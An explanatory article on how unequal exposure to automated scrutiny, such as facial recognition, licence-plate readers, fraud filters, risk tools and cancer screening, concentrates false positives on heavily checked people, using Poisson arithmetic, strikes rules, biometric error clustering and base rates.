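# Uneven exposure to automated scrutiny and the concentration of its errors

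## How the same error rate can produce unequal harm

Automated scrutiny is the use of software to check people, accounts or actions for signs of something unwanted, such as a fugitive's face in a crowd or fraud in a card payment. All such systems make mistakes, and their operators usually describe these mistakes with a single number, the share of innocent cases wrongly flagged. Even when this rate is the same for everyone, most of the mistakes can fall on a few people, because some people are checked far more often than others.

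If a system wrongly flags 1 in every 1,000 innocent cases, an innocent person has a 0.999 probability of getting through one examination unharmed. In a group whose members are each examined 10 times a year, the probability of an innocent person getting through all 10 is 0.999^10, or about 0.99, so the yearly chance of being wrongly flagged at least once is about 1%. In a group whose members are each examined 200 times a year, the probability of getting through them all falls to about 0.82, and the yearly chance of being wrongly flagged at least once rises to about 18%.

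The calculation assumes that each mistake is independent of the last, which often won't be true. A man who looks like a fugitive will still look like him at the next check, so the mistakes will be concentrated on fewer people. The expected total is still 10 mistakes a year for every 1,000 people in the lightly examined group and 200 for every 1,000 in the other.

A *check* is one occasion on which a system examines a person, account or action, such as one face scan, one medical test or one message run through a classifier (a program that sorts its inputs into categories). *Exposure*, or contact rate, is the number of checks on a person or group in a given period. A *flag* is a positive result, indicating that the thing sought is present. A *false positive* is a flag on an innocent case, where "innocent" means only that the thing sought is absent, so a healthy patient is an innocent case.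 The *per-check error rate* is the share of checks on innocent cases that end in a false positive, here 1 in 1,000. The *per-person burden* is the false positives, with their consequences, that one innocent person can expect over a period. In the worked case, it is 0.01 false positives a year in one group and 0.2 in the other.

An accuracy report cannot show that twentyfold gap. Suppose the operator publishes results for 1,000 people from each group. The lightly checked group has 10 false positives in 10,000 checks and the heavily checked group has 200 in 200,000, so the rate is 0.1% in both. Dividing by checks is the right way to judge the software, but it hides the only difference between the groups, which is how often each person is checked. Better software would help everybody a lot but barely change the ratio between the groups. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000, a person's yearly chance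 of a false positive drops to about 0.1% in the lightly checked group and 2% in the heavily checked one.

British police report errors in live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passing faces with a watchlist, as a rate per check. *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition*, a summary of tests on one such system, defines the false positive rate by whether the system would wrongly identify a person in the video stream who has no image on the watchlist, so the rate applies to a single pass by a camera. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports 12 false alerts from more than three million faces in a year, or fewer than one in 250,000. That rate is impressively low, but it doesn't show how many of the three million were repeat scans of the same commuters.

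### Why one group collects more flags

One group may receive more flags than another because its members are checked more often, because the error rate per check is higher for them, or because the thing being checked for is more common among them. Three invented cases, each with 1,000 people per group, show these reasons separately.

A bank's fraud filter checks every card payment and wrongly blocks 1 honest payment in 1,000. Some honest customers use cash for most things and make 50 card payments a year, while others pay for everything by card and make 1,000. On average, the filter wrongly blocks a payment once every 20 years for a customer in the first group and once a year for a customer in the second, solely because it checks more of the second customer's payments.

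A university uses software to watch students during online exams, and every student sits four. The software wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 honest sittings in bright rooms and 10 in 1,000 in dim rooms. Since all students are watched equally often, the difference in wrongful flags comes from the error rate.

A hypothetical tax office runs every return through a program once. One in 100 bakers and one in 10 builders file a false return. For both trades, the program catches 90% of false returns and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 honest ones. Builders are flagged about nine times as often because more of them cheat.

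| Invented case | Group | Checks a year | All flags | False positives | False positives per 1,000 innocent checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | Mostly cash | 50,000 | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| Card payments | Mostly card | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Online exams | Bright rooms | 4,000 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Online exams | Dim rooms | 4,000 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Tax returns | Bakers | 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
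| Tax returns | Builders | 1,000 | 91 | 1 | 1 |

A newspaper that had only the column of all flags could not tell these cases apart. It would also need the denominator (the number of checks or people behind each count) and the truth about the cases. The bank's payment log is nearly enough for the first case, because once the flags are known to be false, dividing them by the number of payments removes the gap. The exam log shows equal numbers of sittings, so someone has to find out whether the flagged students cheated, or run the software on recordings of students known to be honest. The tax case needs the most work, because auditors must examine both the flagged returns and a random sample of the unflagged ones, with equal care for both trades. If they examine builders' books more closely, detection bias will lead them to find more problems there even if builders' returns are no worse.

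Real systems do show unequal error rates per check. British police also search still images, such as those from security cameras or phones, against the photographs in the Police National Database. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* gives the false positive rates testers found for one algorithm used in those searches: 0.04% for white subjects, 4% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. Among Black subjects, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. The gaps appeared at a lower accuracy setting, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*, and the Home Office responded that it had procured a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias. Differences in the number of searches cannot explain a hundredfold gap, because the rates are already calculated per search.

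### How the causes run together

The tax example held the error rate fixed while the true rate changed, but in many real systems the error rate changes with the true rate. Suppose a program gives each person a risk score and flags everyone who scores 60% or more. Suppose the scores are accurate, so that 60% of the people who score 60% have what the program is meant to detect. In a group of 1,000 people, 100 score 60% and 900 score 10%. The program flags 40 of the 850 innocent people, or 4.7%. In another group of 1,000, 300 people score 60% and 700 score 10%, and the program flags 120 of the 750 innocent people, or 16%. A flag is correct 60% of the time in both groups, but an innocent person in the higher-risk group is more than three times as likely to be flagged.

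*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) states that unless a classifier predicts perfectly, groups with different true rates will generally have different false positive rates. So a gap in error rates does not by itself show that the software is at fault. According to *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), the gap may arise because the groups differ in their true rates, because the scores are miscalibrated, or both. Scores are miscalibrated when the same score corresponds to different real frequencies in different groups.

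Heavier policing in the past can also raise a group's error rate today. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, models the tools that estimate whether a defendant will commit a violent offence if released before trial. Many such tools count entries on a person's record, such as earlier arrests and missed court dates. In the model, 3% of each of two groups would go on to offend, and the tool checks for ten possible entries. Among people who would not offend, any given entry is present for 15% of the less-policed group and 35% of the more-policed group. The tool catches 62.4% of future offenders in both groups, but its false positive rate is 1.1% in the less-policed group and 14.8% in the more-policed group. As a result, a flag is correct 64% of the time in the less-policed group and 11% of the time in the more-policed group.

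Those figures follow from parameters that Pollanen chose, including the assumption that heavier policing adds entries to the records of harmless people and none to the records of offenders. When Pollanen relaxes that assumption somewhat, the gap in how often a flag is correct narrows from about sixfold to about fivefold. Data from Broward County, Florida, fit the pattern, with Black defendants having 1.8 times as many recorded risk factors as white defendants and 2.9 times the false positive rate, but they cannot show that policing produced the extra entries. Auditors who looked only at today's checks would find a higher error rate and attribute it to the tool, even though in the model the difference began years earlier with how often police stopped people.

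The choice of denominator can shift a result just as much. *On Racial Disparities in Recent Fatal Police Shootings* (Mentch, 2019) compared the race of people whom US police shot dead between January 2015 and July 2016 with what chance would produce. The disparity was overwhelming when measured against the racial make-up of the local population, but substantially smaller when measured against that of local arrests. Arrests are closer to a count of contacts, so the arrest comparison bears on what happens once an officer and a person meet. But arrests also depend on where officers patrol, so this comparison leaves out any excess that patrols create. Neither comparison is wrong, but they measure different things, and a reader who sees only one will probably assume it covers both.

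### Where unequal exposure comes from

The placement of surveillance devices is the most visible source of unequal harm. In November 2025 a federal judge unsealed the locations of 614 automatic licence-plate readers in Hampton Roads, a coastal region of Virginia. These cameras photograph every passing car and store the plate in a database that police can search. *Surveillance Inequality* (Keener, Finn and Baird, 2026) mapped the cameras against race and poverty. Majority-Black census tracts (small areas that the census treats as neighbourhoods) had four times as many cameras as majority-white ones (WHRO, *Flock cameras in Hampton Roads surveil Black communities more intensely*, 2026). About 80% of majority-Black tracts had at least one camera, compared with fewer than 40% of majority-white tracts (Ludwig, *In Virginia, Racism and Redlining Are Fueling a Flock Camera Backlash*, 2026).

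Police in the region told WHRO that crime explains the pattern, and the chief in Newport News said that violence and calls for service determine where cameras go. London's police similarly say their face-scanning deployments focus on crime hotspots, which often overlap with deprived areas, though SE Londoner found that the resulting arrests are not distributed across the city in the same way as offences. Crime may well justify a camera, but that does not reduce the number of checks on an innocent person who lives beside it.

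Placement also differs between systems. In *Surveillance camera prevalence and racial diversity in ten US cities*, Dahir, Sheng and colleagues used computer vision and human checking to find cameras in Google Street View images. Cameras were most common in racially diverse neighbourhoods, and predominantly Black neighbourhoods had fewer than comparable ones, even after the analysis accounted for crime. This is compatible with the Virginia finding because the Virginia study counted plate readers from one police supplier, while Dahir and colleagues counted any visible camera on a building, pole or streetlight, whether a shop or a police force owned it. Exposure therefore has to be measured separately for each system.

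Even a camera count is only a stand-in, because cameras photograph whoever drives past, residents or not. Direct counts of contacts are rare, but a lawsuit produced one. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), the city's 176 cameras photographed two law-abiding drivers' cars about 475 and 325 times in four and a half months. The lower figure is roughly 870 a year, more than four times the exposure of the heavily checked group in the worked case. Each photograph is a check in the sense used here, since police get an immediate alert when a camera detects a car on their "hotlist". The city said the count included duplicate pictures taken seconds apart, and the drivers said it left out incomplete plate reads.

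People also differ in how much they use the places and services that automated systems monitor. A courier passes more cameras than a pensioner, and someone who works all day with an AI chatbot sends more messages through its safety classifiers than someone who asks it for a recipe once a month. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, Pollanen (2025) identifies occupation, daily routine and neighbourhood as reasons exposure varies within a demographic group, and recommends that audits measure each group's exposure as well as overall false alerts. The paper's argument is mathematical and has not been tested on data from working surveillance systems.

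People who depend on public programmes face checks that richer people don't, because they have to hand over records to get help. A family that applies for housing aid or food support gives an agency its records at each application and renewal, and software can screen them every time. Virginia Eubanks documented in 2018 how automated systems treat symptoms of deprivation as risk factors, so the records count against the people who had to supply them.

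Finally, a past record can lead to further scrutiny. The Police National Database holds more than 19 million custody photographs, Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, and police run about 25,000 face searches against it every month. Someone whose photograph is on file can come up as a candidate in any of those searches without going near a camera. If officers act on the match, their visit may add a new entry to the person's record and make further scrutiny more likely, starting a feedback loop.

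### The kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence covers all of this, so the discussion draws on several. It starts with the mathematics of how exposure affects people when everything else is equal, including under a strikes rule, which acts only when a person has gathered a set number of flags. It then turns to medicine, because doctors can sometimes compare how hard they looked with how many patients fell ill or died. Simulations of policing add the effect of time, since what patrols find can decide where they go next, and field evidence tests whether real patrols behave as the simulations predict. The discussion then covers records of systems that scan or select people, which contain real numbers but often lack the denominator, followed by automated checks on internet and AI users and monitors that watch AI agents (AI models that carry out a task through a series of actions, such as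 running code or browsing). The dispute over whether equal error rates are enough follows the evidence, along with the corrections that people have proposed or tried.

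## The mathematics of repeated checks

A fourfold difference in exposure can produce a twofold, fourfold or twentyfold difference in harm, depending on how many flags it takes to harm a person. If an innocent person undergoes n checks in a year, each with error rate a, they can expect n × a false positives. This holds even when one mistake makes the next more likely, because the expected number of errors is the sum of the error rates whether or not the checks are independent.

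If the checks are independent, as in the earlier worked example, the chance of at least one false positive in n checks is 1 − (1 − a)^n, where (1 − a)^n is the chance of having none.

Suppose the false-positive rate a is 0.5%, and a pensioner undergoes 100 checks a year and a courier 400. The pensioner can expect 0.5 false positives a year and the courier 2, four times as many. The chance of at least one in a year is 39% for the pensioner and 87% for the courier, only 2.2 times as high, because many of the courier's extra false positives fall in years that already contain one.

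A strikes rule has the opposite effect. If a platform suspends every account that gets three flags in a year, it suspends 1.4% of innocent people who are checked as often as the pensioner and 32% of those checked as often as the courier. With the same software, checking innocent people four times as often makes them between 22 and 23 times as likely to be suspended.

| Flags needed before the operator acts | Chance with 100 checks | Chance with 400 checks | Ratio |
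|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 87% | 2.2 |
| 2 | 9.0% | 59% | 6.6 |
| 3 | 1.4% | 32% | 22.9 |
| 4 | 0.17% | 14% | 85 |
| 5 | 0.016% | 5.2% | 329 |

The right comparison depends on the consequences of a flag. If each flag means a ten-minute conversation with an officer, the courier loses four times as much time as the pensioner. If a single flag can lead to someone losing their job, the courier's risk is about twice the pensioner's. It reaches twenty times or more only when the operator waits for several flags before acting. The same arithmetic applies to two AI agents when one takes 400 monitored actions in a run and the other takes 100.

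### Why the third flag is so unequal

The Poisson distribution explains the strikes result. It gives the probability of 0, 1, 2 or more events when there are many opportunities for an event and each has a small chance of producing one. Its only input is the average number of events, λ, which here is n × a. The probability is about e^(−λ) for no flags and e^(−λ) × λ^j / j! for exactly j flags, where e ≈ 2.718 and j! means 1 × 2 × ... × j.

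In the formula, going from j − 1 flags to j multiplies the probability by λ/j. The factor λ appears because another flag could come from any of about n checks, each of which raises a flag with probability a. Dividing by j avoids counting the same set of flags once for every order in which they could arrive.

For the pensioner, λ is 0.5 and the probability of no flags is 0.607. Multiplying successively by 0.5, 0.25 and 0.17 gives probabilities of 0.303, 0.076 and 0.013 for one, two and three flags. For the courier, λ is 2 and the probability of no flags is 0.135. The multipliers are 2, 1 and 0.67, so the probabilities of one, two and three flags are 0.271, 0.271 and 0.180. Each of the courier's multipliers is four times the pensioner's, which over three steps gives a factor of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. The courier's lower probability of no flags reduces this, so the courier is about 14 times as likely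 to have exactly three flags. For three or more flags, the ratio is above 22.

The ratio is therefore largest when flags are rare. If better software cuts the error rate from 0.5% to 0.05%, the chance of three flags falls to 0.002% for the pensioner and 0.11% for the courier. The courier's risk has dropped almost three-hundredfold, but the ratio has grown to nearly 60. If the error rate instead rises to 5%, 88% of pensioners and practically all couriers reach three flags, so the ratio falls close to 1. A ratio alone is a poor guide to how much harm a system does, and the middle columns of the table above matter as well as the last.

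The Poisson formula is a close approximation. For 1,000 checks at 0.5%, Pollanen finds that it differs from the exact probabilities by only about 0.001 for any outcome.

### Pollanen's result on exposure

In the 2025 paper on surveillance failure, Pollanen applies this to systems that compare people with many lists at once, such as places near unsolved crimes or suspicious kinds of payment. The system flags anyone who matches at least m of k items, and an innocent person has a small chance p of matching each item by coincidence. With 1,000 items, a 0.5% chance on each and a threshold of 15, an innocent person matches 5 items on average and has about a 0.0226% chance of being flagged, so a city of a million innocent people produces about 226 false alerts. The chance of matching 15 items chosen in advance is only about 3 in 10^35, but there are about 7 × 10^32 ways to choose 15 items from 1,000,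 and matching any of these sets triggers an alert.

Pollanen then compares two groups of equal size under the same threshold. The average number of chance matches is at or above the threshold in the heavily exposed group and below it in the other. Pollanen proves that the ratio of the heavily exposed group's false alerts to the other group's grows at least exponentially as the threshold rises, provided that the heavily exposed group's average keeps up with the threshold. At least about half of that group then always reaches the threshold, while the other group's chance of reaching it shrinks faster and faster.

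If one group's average is four times the other's, raising the threshold and both averages in proportion quickly widens the ratio between the shares that reach the threshold. With a threshold of 3 and averages of 0.75 and 3, about 4% of one group and 58% of the other reach it, a ratio of 14. With a threshold of 10 and averages of 2.5 and 10, the shares are 0.03% and 54%, a ratio of nearly 2,000.

The paper's example has two neighbourhoods of 100,000 people, 100 items and a threshold of 3 matches. The chance of a coincidental match on each item is 0.5% in the lightly watched neighbourhood and 2% in the heavily watched one, so the average number of coincidental matches per person is 0.5 and 2 respectively. The lightly watched neighbourhood gets about 1,400 false alerts and the heavily watched one about 32,300, or 96% of the total. An average of 2 is below the threshold of 3, so the exponential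 theorem does not strictly cover this case, but the Poisson formula still gives the numbers directly.

These probabilities are the same as the pensioner's and the courier's, but for a different reason. The pensioner and the courier differ only in their number of checks, whereas Pollanen's neighbourhoods differ only in how often each comparison goes wrong. The Poisson formula depends only on the product of the number of checks and the error rate, so 100 comparisons at 2% and 400 at 0.5% give almost identical results.

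A second theorem is that if one group's expected number of false alerts is far larger than everyone else's combined, the chance that the system produces any false alert is nearly the same as the chance that it produces one in that group. An overall reliability figure then mostly describes the most heavily watched people, even when they are a small part of the population.

The proofs rest on several assumptions. One person's matches must be independent of each other and of other people's matches. Everybody in the model is innocent, so it measures false alerts and leaves out how many real targets a rule would catch. And both groups face one threshold, fixed in advance. Pollanen concludes that adjusting a threshold cannot remove the disparity. For a common threshold that is right about the ratio, which rises from 23 to 329 in the table as the rule goes from three flags to five. But the courier's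 own risk falls from 32% to 5.2%, and a courier would surely prefer the stricter rule. (Thresholds that differ by group raise questions of fairness that belong with the other corrections.)

A fixed threshold also becomes easier to reach over time, as records accumulate. Pollanen imagines a border system that starts with 100 items per traveller, a 1% chance of a coincidental match on each and a threshold of 5 matches, with the number of items growing by 50% a year. After about four years, the average innocent traveller has 5 chance matches. Raising the threshold gains little time, since the average reaches 3 after 2.7 years and 10 after only 5.7.

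A strikes rule whose flags never expire has the same weakness, even if nobody collects more data. After four years the pensioner has been through 400 checks and has a 32% chance of three flags, the same as the courier's after one year. By then the courier's chance is about 99%. The ratio between their chances has fallen to about 3, but the gap has grown from 31 percentage points to 66.

#### The census illustration

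Surveillance operators rarely publish their data, so Pollanen illustrates the theory with public US census records on 30,162 adults. He defines 15 yes-or-no attributes, such as being married, earning more than $50,000, being self-employed or having a graduate degree, and counts how many each person has. Asian and Pacific Islander men had the highest average, 3.68, which was 2.5 times the lowest, 1.49, among Black women. The share of Asian and Pacific Islander men with at least three attributes was 4.1 times the share of Black women. The ratio was 8.7 for at least four attributes, 15.5 for at least five, 30.3 for at least six and 107 for at least seven.

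The ratio of 107 depends on very few people. About 46 of the 601 Asian and Pacific Islander men had seven or more attributes, compared with just one of the 1,399 Black women, so one more woman would have halved the ratio. Its size is still about right, since the Poisson formula with averages of 3.68 and 1.49 predicts a ratio of about 90. The census confirms only that a modest gap in averages becomes a very large gap at the extreme. It cannot illustrate unequal surveillance, because everyone was compared with the same 15 attributes, which are ordinary facts of life that no police force treats as suspicious in this form.

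The census data also violate the theory's assumption that attributes are independent. For example, someone with a graduate degree is more likely to have a professional job and a high income. Across the whole sample, 5.9% of people had at least six attributes, whereas the Poisson formula predicts 3.7%.

### When the same mistake repeats

Errors in automated checks also cluster on the same people. A traveller who shares a name and date of birth with someone on a watchlist will match the watchlist at every booking, and a person who looks like a fugitive will keep setting off facial recognition cameras.

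Suppose 2% of people have faces that are hard for the software to tell apart from others, and the error rate is 20% for them and 0.1% for everyone else. The overall rate is still almost exactly 0.5%. In a third, extreme case, the software always flags the same five people in every thousand and never flags anyone else.

| How the errors fall | Three or more flags, 100 checks | Three or more flags, 400 checks | Who gets the flags |
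|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.4% | 32% | Spread across everyone |
| 2% of people are easy to mismatch | 2.0% | 2.8% | 2% of people get 80% of them |
| Always the same people | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% of people get all of them |

The 23-fold gap between light and heavy exposure falls to 1.4-fold when a few people are easy to mismatch, and disappears when the errors always hit the same people. Almost anyone the software regularly confuses reaches three flags whether they are checked lightly or heavily, and almost nobody else does. The strikes result therefore depends heavily on errors being independent, and an operator who assumes they are may greatly overstate how many heavily checked people a rule will catch by mistake.

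The inequality remains, but it now lies mainly between people who are easily mismatched and people who are not. An easily mismatched pensioner can expect 20 false positives a year and an easily mismatched courier 80, while a typical courier can expect 0.4. Appeals may not help, because a wrongly suspended user who gets an account back will lose it again within weeks.

Pollanen accounts for dependence by using an effective number of checks. If a person's movements on one day predict those of the following month, a year of daily observations carries about as much information as 6 independent ones. Pollanen concludes that positive correlation makes false alerts more common than the independent formula predicts, but calls the calculation heuristic. In the table above, the conclusion holds for 100 checks, where correlation raises the chance of reaching three flags from 1.4% to 2.0%, but not for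 400, where it lowers the chance from 32% to 2.8%. Correlation groups errors together, which makes unusually high counts more likely. When an ordinary courier already has a good chance of reaching the threshold, this grouping gives a few couriers more flags than they need to reach it and leaves most with too few.

#### Goats, lambs and wolves

Researchers in biometrics, the recognition of people by their bodies or behaviour, use animal names to classify people by how easily they are recognised or confused with others. *How Unique Is a Face* (2021) lists sheep, who are easy to recognise; goats, who are hard to recognise; lambs, who are easy to imitate; and wolves, who are good at imitating others. Yager and Dunstone (2010) added four more animals, which combine how well a person matches their own records with how well they match other people's, and tested for all of them in faces, fingerprints,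 irises, speech and typing patterns. Chameleons, for example, match both themselves and other people well, while worms match other people well and themselves badly. The whole collection is called the biometric menagerie.

When face-scanning cameras raise false alerts, who is harmed depends on whether a lamb or a wolf is involved. A lamb on a watchlist causes false alerts on the many passers-by who resemble the stored photograph. A wolf in the crowd resembles many people on the list, and so is falsely flagged at every camera.

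Davies, Innes and Dawson (2018), in *An Evaluation of South Wales Police's Use of Automated Facial Recognition*, found lambs, people whose stored images are unusually prone to false matches, in a deployed system. South Wales Police scanned crowds at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff against a watchlist of 1,200 people. Fifteen of them accounted for more than a quarter of the 2,632 matches. The police had also enrolled some of their own staff to test the system, and five of those accounted for 44% of the staff matches, none of which operators recorded as correct. At a boxing match that October, the stored image of one woman matched nine different people, men as well as women, and every match was wrong. The force replaced the algorithm that autumn, so these results are a poor guide to current error rates, but they show how unevenly errors can be distributed.

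Researchers disagree somewhat about whether the animal labels describe people. *The Biometric Menagerie (2012)*, a critique based on iris recognition, argues that the labels belong to the stored templates, the digital records that the software compares, and not to their owners. The Cardiff results largely support this. Of the 15 people who matched most often, 13 had photographs from uncontrolled settings, and many were squinting, smiling or holding their heads at an angle. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) studied a different problem, people who appear in both the training and test data of face-recognition software, and found a more extreme form of the same effect. A third of all flagged matches led to a stored image with no discernible face, such as a blank crop, and 30 images accounted for 184 flags. If bad records are the cause, the operator can fix the problem by replacing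 them.

Better photographs can't prevent every false match, though. *Testing the Performance of Face Recognition for People with Down Syndrome* (2024) found that, in every system tested, photographs of different people with Down syndrome scored as more alike than photographs of different people without it. Image quality was in the same range for both groups, so it cannot explain the result. The College of Policing's *Watchlist* guidance warns that putting a young person's image on a watchlist may produce more false alerts on young children, because software is less able to tell them apart. In both cases the resemblance comes from the faces, or from how the software represents them, so a new photograph would not remove it.

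In *Biometric zoos*, Teli, Beveridge and colleagues (2011) asked whether someone who is a lamb or a goat for one algorithm remains one for another. If the labels change with the software, a new system will burden different people. If they persist, the same people will have trouble with every system, and buying from several suppliers won't protect them.

The size of the watchlist matters as well as the faces on it. The software compares each scanned face with everyone on the list, so the formula for repeated checks applies within a single scan. If each comparison has a 1 in a million chance of a false match, a scan against 1,000 people has about a 0.1% chance of producing at least one. A scan against 17,000, roughly the size of the Metropolitan Police's watchlist according to The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026), has about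 a 1.7% chance. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews research showing that a larger collection of faces is more likely to contain a strong lookalike, and that accuracy falls steadily as the collection grows from 1,000 to 64,000 people. Operators can compensate by requiring a closer match, but they then miss more of the people they want. The Home Office's *Live Facial Recognition Standard Operating Procedures* (2025), written for immigration officers at ports, requires planners to consider adjusting the match threshold for an individual image, which directly addresses lambs, the people on the list whose images attract unusually many false matches.

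### How often a flag is right

The analysis so far assumes that everyone checked is innocent. When some people are true targets, an officer looking at a flag wants to know how likely it is to be correct. That depends on both the error rate and the base rate, which is the share of checks that fall on true targets.

The Home Office procedures set a false alert rate of 1 in 1,000. Suppose a system with that rate scans a million faces and recognises 90% of the wanted people among them.

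| Wanted people among the faces | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

In general, Bayes' rule gives the share of flags that are correct as s × b / (s × b + a × (1 − b)), where b is the base rate, s is the share of true targets that the system flags, and a is the share of everyone else that it wrongly flags. If one person in 10,000 is wanted and the system wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, the chance that a flagged person is the wanted one is 8%. The mistake of concluding that it is 99.9% is called the prosecutor's fallacy.

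At the 2017 final in Cardiff, operators confirmed 78 of the 2,632 matches, or 3%. By the Six Nations rugby matches in early 2018 the figure was 46%, which Davies and colleagues attribute to the new algorithm and to operators who knew the system better. Even a very low error rate does not guarantee useful flags when hardly anyone on the watchlist walks past. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a campaign group's account of a newspaper story, reports that British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces and got one false alert and no correct ones. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 would have produced about 330 false alerts, so the software did very well by that standard. One alert is too few to estimate how often a flag is right.

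Pollanen uses the same reasoning to settle an old argument between two statisticians over DNA databases. Stockmarr held that searching a large database weakens a match, because a bigger search produces more coincidences. Balding held that a match keeps its value however the police found it. A standard DNA profile matches a stranger about once in 10^12 comparisons, so a search of a million profiles has about a one-in-a-million chance of producing a coincidental match, and Balding is right in practice. The system that flags anyone matching 15 of 1,000 items produces 226 coincidental flags per million people. If the city contained 10 real targets and the system caught all of them, only 10 of the 236 flags would be correct, so Stockmarr's caution applies.

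The base-rate calculation leaves out how often each person is checked, which affects the burden on a person but not the reliability of a flag. Suppose the error rate is again 0.5%, and that 1,000 people have the pensioner's exposure and 1,000 have the courier's. Each group contains 10 true targets, and each check on a target has a 90% chance of producing a flag. The pensioners' group yields 900 correct flags and 495 false ones, and the couriers' group yields 3,600 and 1,980. In both groups 65% of flags are correct, so an officer has equally good grounds for acting on a flag in either. But an innocent courier still gets 2 false positives a year, compared with 0.5 for an innocent pensioner.

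Under a three-strikes rule, suspensions are less reliable for couriers than for pensioners, even though each flag is equally reliable in both groups. If checks are independent, all 10 targets in each group easily reach three flags, but so do about 14 of the 990 innocent pensioners and about 320 of the 990 innocent couriers. True targets therefore make up 42% of the suspended pensioners and 3% of the suspended couriers, so three flags are fairly good evidence against someone with 100 checks and almost none against someone with 400.

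## What medicine learned about looking harder

Doctors find more disease when they look harder, and they have argued for decades over how much of it was worth finding. They can argue from evidence because medical records often include both the number of people examined and the number who later fell ill or died.

*Detection bias*, which epidemiologists also call surveillance bias, is an apparent difference between groups that arises because one was examined more closely. During the COVID-19 pandemic, new variants of the virus seemed to keep arising in the United Kingdom and South Africa. Health Journalism Glossary's *Surveillance bias* attributes this to those countries' far better systems for finding variants. Similarly, a hospital that searches carefully for infections reports more of them and so appears to perform worse.

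Missing more cases in one group than in another can also hide a real difference or create a false one. According to Catalog of Bias' *Detection bias*, researchers found that smokers had less basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, than people who had never smoked, but then found that the smokers had also had fewer skin examinations. Obese men tend to have larger prostates, so a biopsy needle is more likely to miss a tumour, and studies that ignore this understate the link between obesity and prostate cancer.

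*Verification bias* arises when only some patients get the definitive test. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have a disease. The screening test flags 60 of the sick people and 90 of the healthy ones. Doctors then take a biopsy, which always gives the right answer, from everyone with a flag but from only one in ten of the others. They confirm 60 cases among the flagged patients and 4 among the rest, so the screening test appears to catch 94% of cases when it really catches 60%. Its false positive rate appears to be 53% instead of the true 10%, because the biopsies cover all 90 false positives but only 81 of the 810 healthy people without a flag. The clinic can recover both true figures by counting each biopsied patient without a flag ten times, provided that doctors picked those patients at random and not because they looked ill.

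*Overdiagnosis* means finding a real disease that would never have caused symptoms or death. It is easy to confuse with a false positive, but it affects patients very differently. A woman with a false positive on a breast scan has some frightening weeks, and perhaps a biopsy, before her doctor tells her she is well. An overdiagnosed woman does have cancer cells, so no further test will clear her, and she may have an operation and take medicine for life. Neither she nor her doctor can ever know that the treatment was unnecessary. Because the disease is real, accuracy reports count overdiagnosis as a correct result.

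### Ten years of mammograms

Mammography, or X-ray screening for breast cancer, shows how false positives accumulate when healthy people are checked repeatedly. *Ten-Year Risk of False Positive Screening Mammograms and Clinical Breast Examinations* (Elmore et al., 1998) covers ten years of records for 2,400 American women, who had a median of four mammograms each. About 6.5% of the mammograms were false positives, and 23.8% of the women had at least one false positive. That is almost exactly the share expected from four independent checks at that rate. For ten mammograms, the same calculation gives 49%, as did the study's statistical model, but this match is weaker evidence because few of the women had ten.

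Hubbard and colleagues (2011) used a much larger set of records, covering nearly 170,000 women. They estimated that a woman who started screening at 40 and went every year had a 61% chance of at least one false recall within ten years, compared with 42% for a woman who went every other year. The chances of a mistaken biopsy recommendation were 7.0% and 4.8%. Halving the number of screenings therefore cut a healthy woman's risk of either error by about a third.

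The error rate per check also depended on exposure. Doctors wrongly recalled 16.3% of women after a first mammogram but 9.6% after a later one, and having earlier images to compare roughly halved the odds of a false recall. A woman who goes regularly therefore gets fewer false positives per mammogram but more in total. A system that kept no record of the people it had already cleared would not have this lower error rate for the people it checked most often. Mammography also differs from most surveillance in that the woman who bears the false alarms can benefit if the scan finds a dangerous tumour.

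### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

South Korea launched a national cancer screening programme in 1999. It did not cover thyroid cancer, but clinics offered cheap ultrasound scans of the neck, and many women had one while being screened for breast cancer. *Thyroid fine-needle aspiration biopsy positively correlates with increased diagnosis of thyroid cancer* reports that diagnoses rose from 6.9 per 100,000 people in 2000 to 71.3 in 2013.

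Ahn, Kim and Welch reported in *Korea's thyroid-cancer "epidemic"* (2014) that Korea's rate of thyroid-cancer diagnosis in 2011 was 15 times the 1993 rate, while deaths from the disease had stayed stable. They attributed the increase to overdiagnosis through widespread screening. A real epidemic would need a cause, but *Role of breast cancer screening in the overdiagnosis of thyroid cancer* notes that no Korean study or news report had described a rise in the obvious candidates, radiation exposure and iodine from seafood.

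Most of the new patients had surgery. Lumley (2014), in *What overdiagnosis looks like*, quotes an analysis of insurance claims for more than 15,000 of them, in which about 11% had hypoparathyroidism, a shortage of the hormone that controls calcium in the blood, and 2% had a paralysed vocal cord. Most patients also need thyroid hormone for the rest of their lives. These are serious harms to people, many of whom had tumours that would never have troubled them.

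Those harms fell disproportionately on well-off people. *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2020) divided Korean adults into fifths by income, using national insurance records and a survey on screening.

| Thyroid cancer in South Korea | Poorest fifth | Richest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Screened in the previous two years (mid-2012 to mid-2014) | 12.0% | 26.1% |
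| Diagnosed in 2012, per 100,000 | 84.8 | 148.3 |
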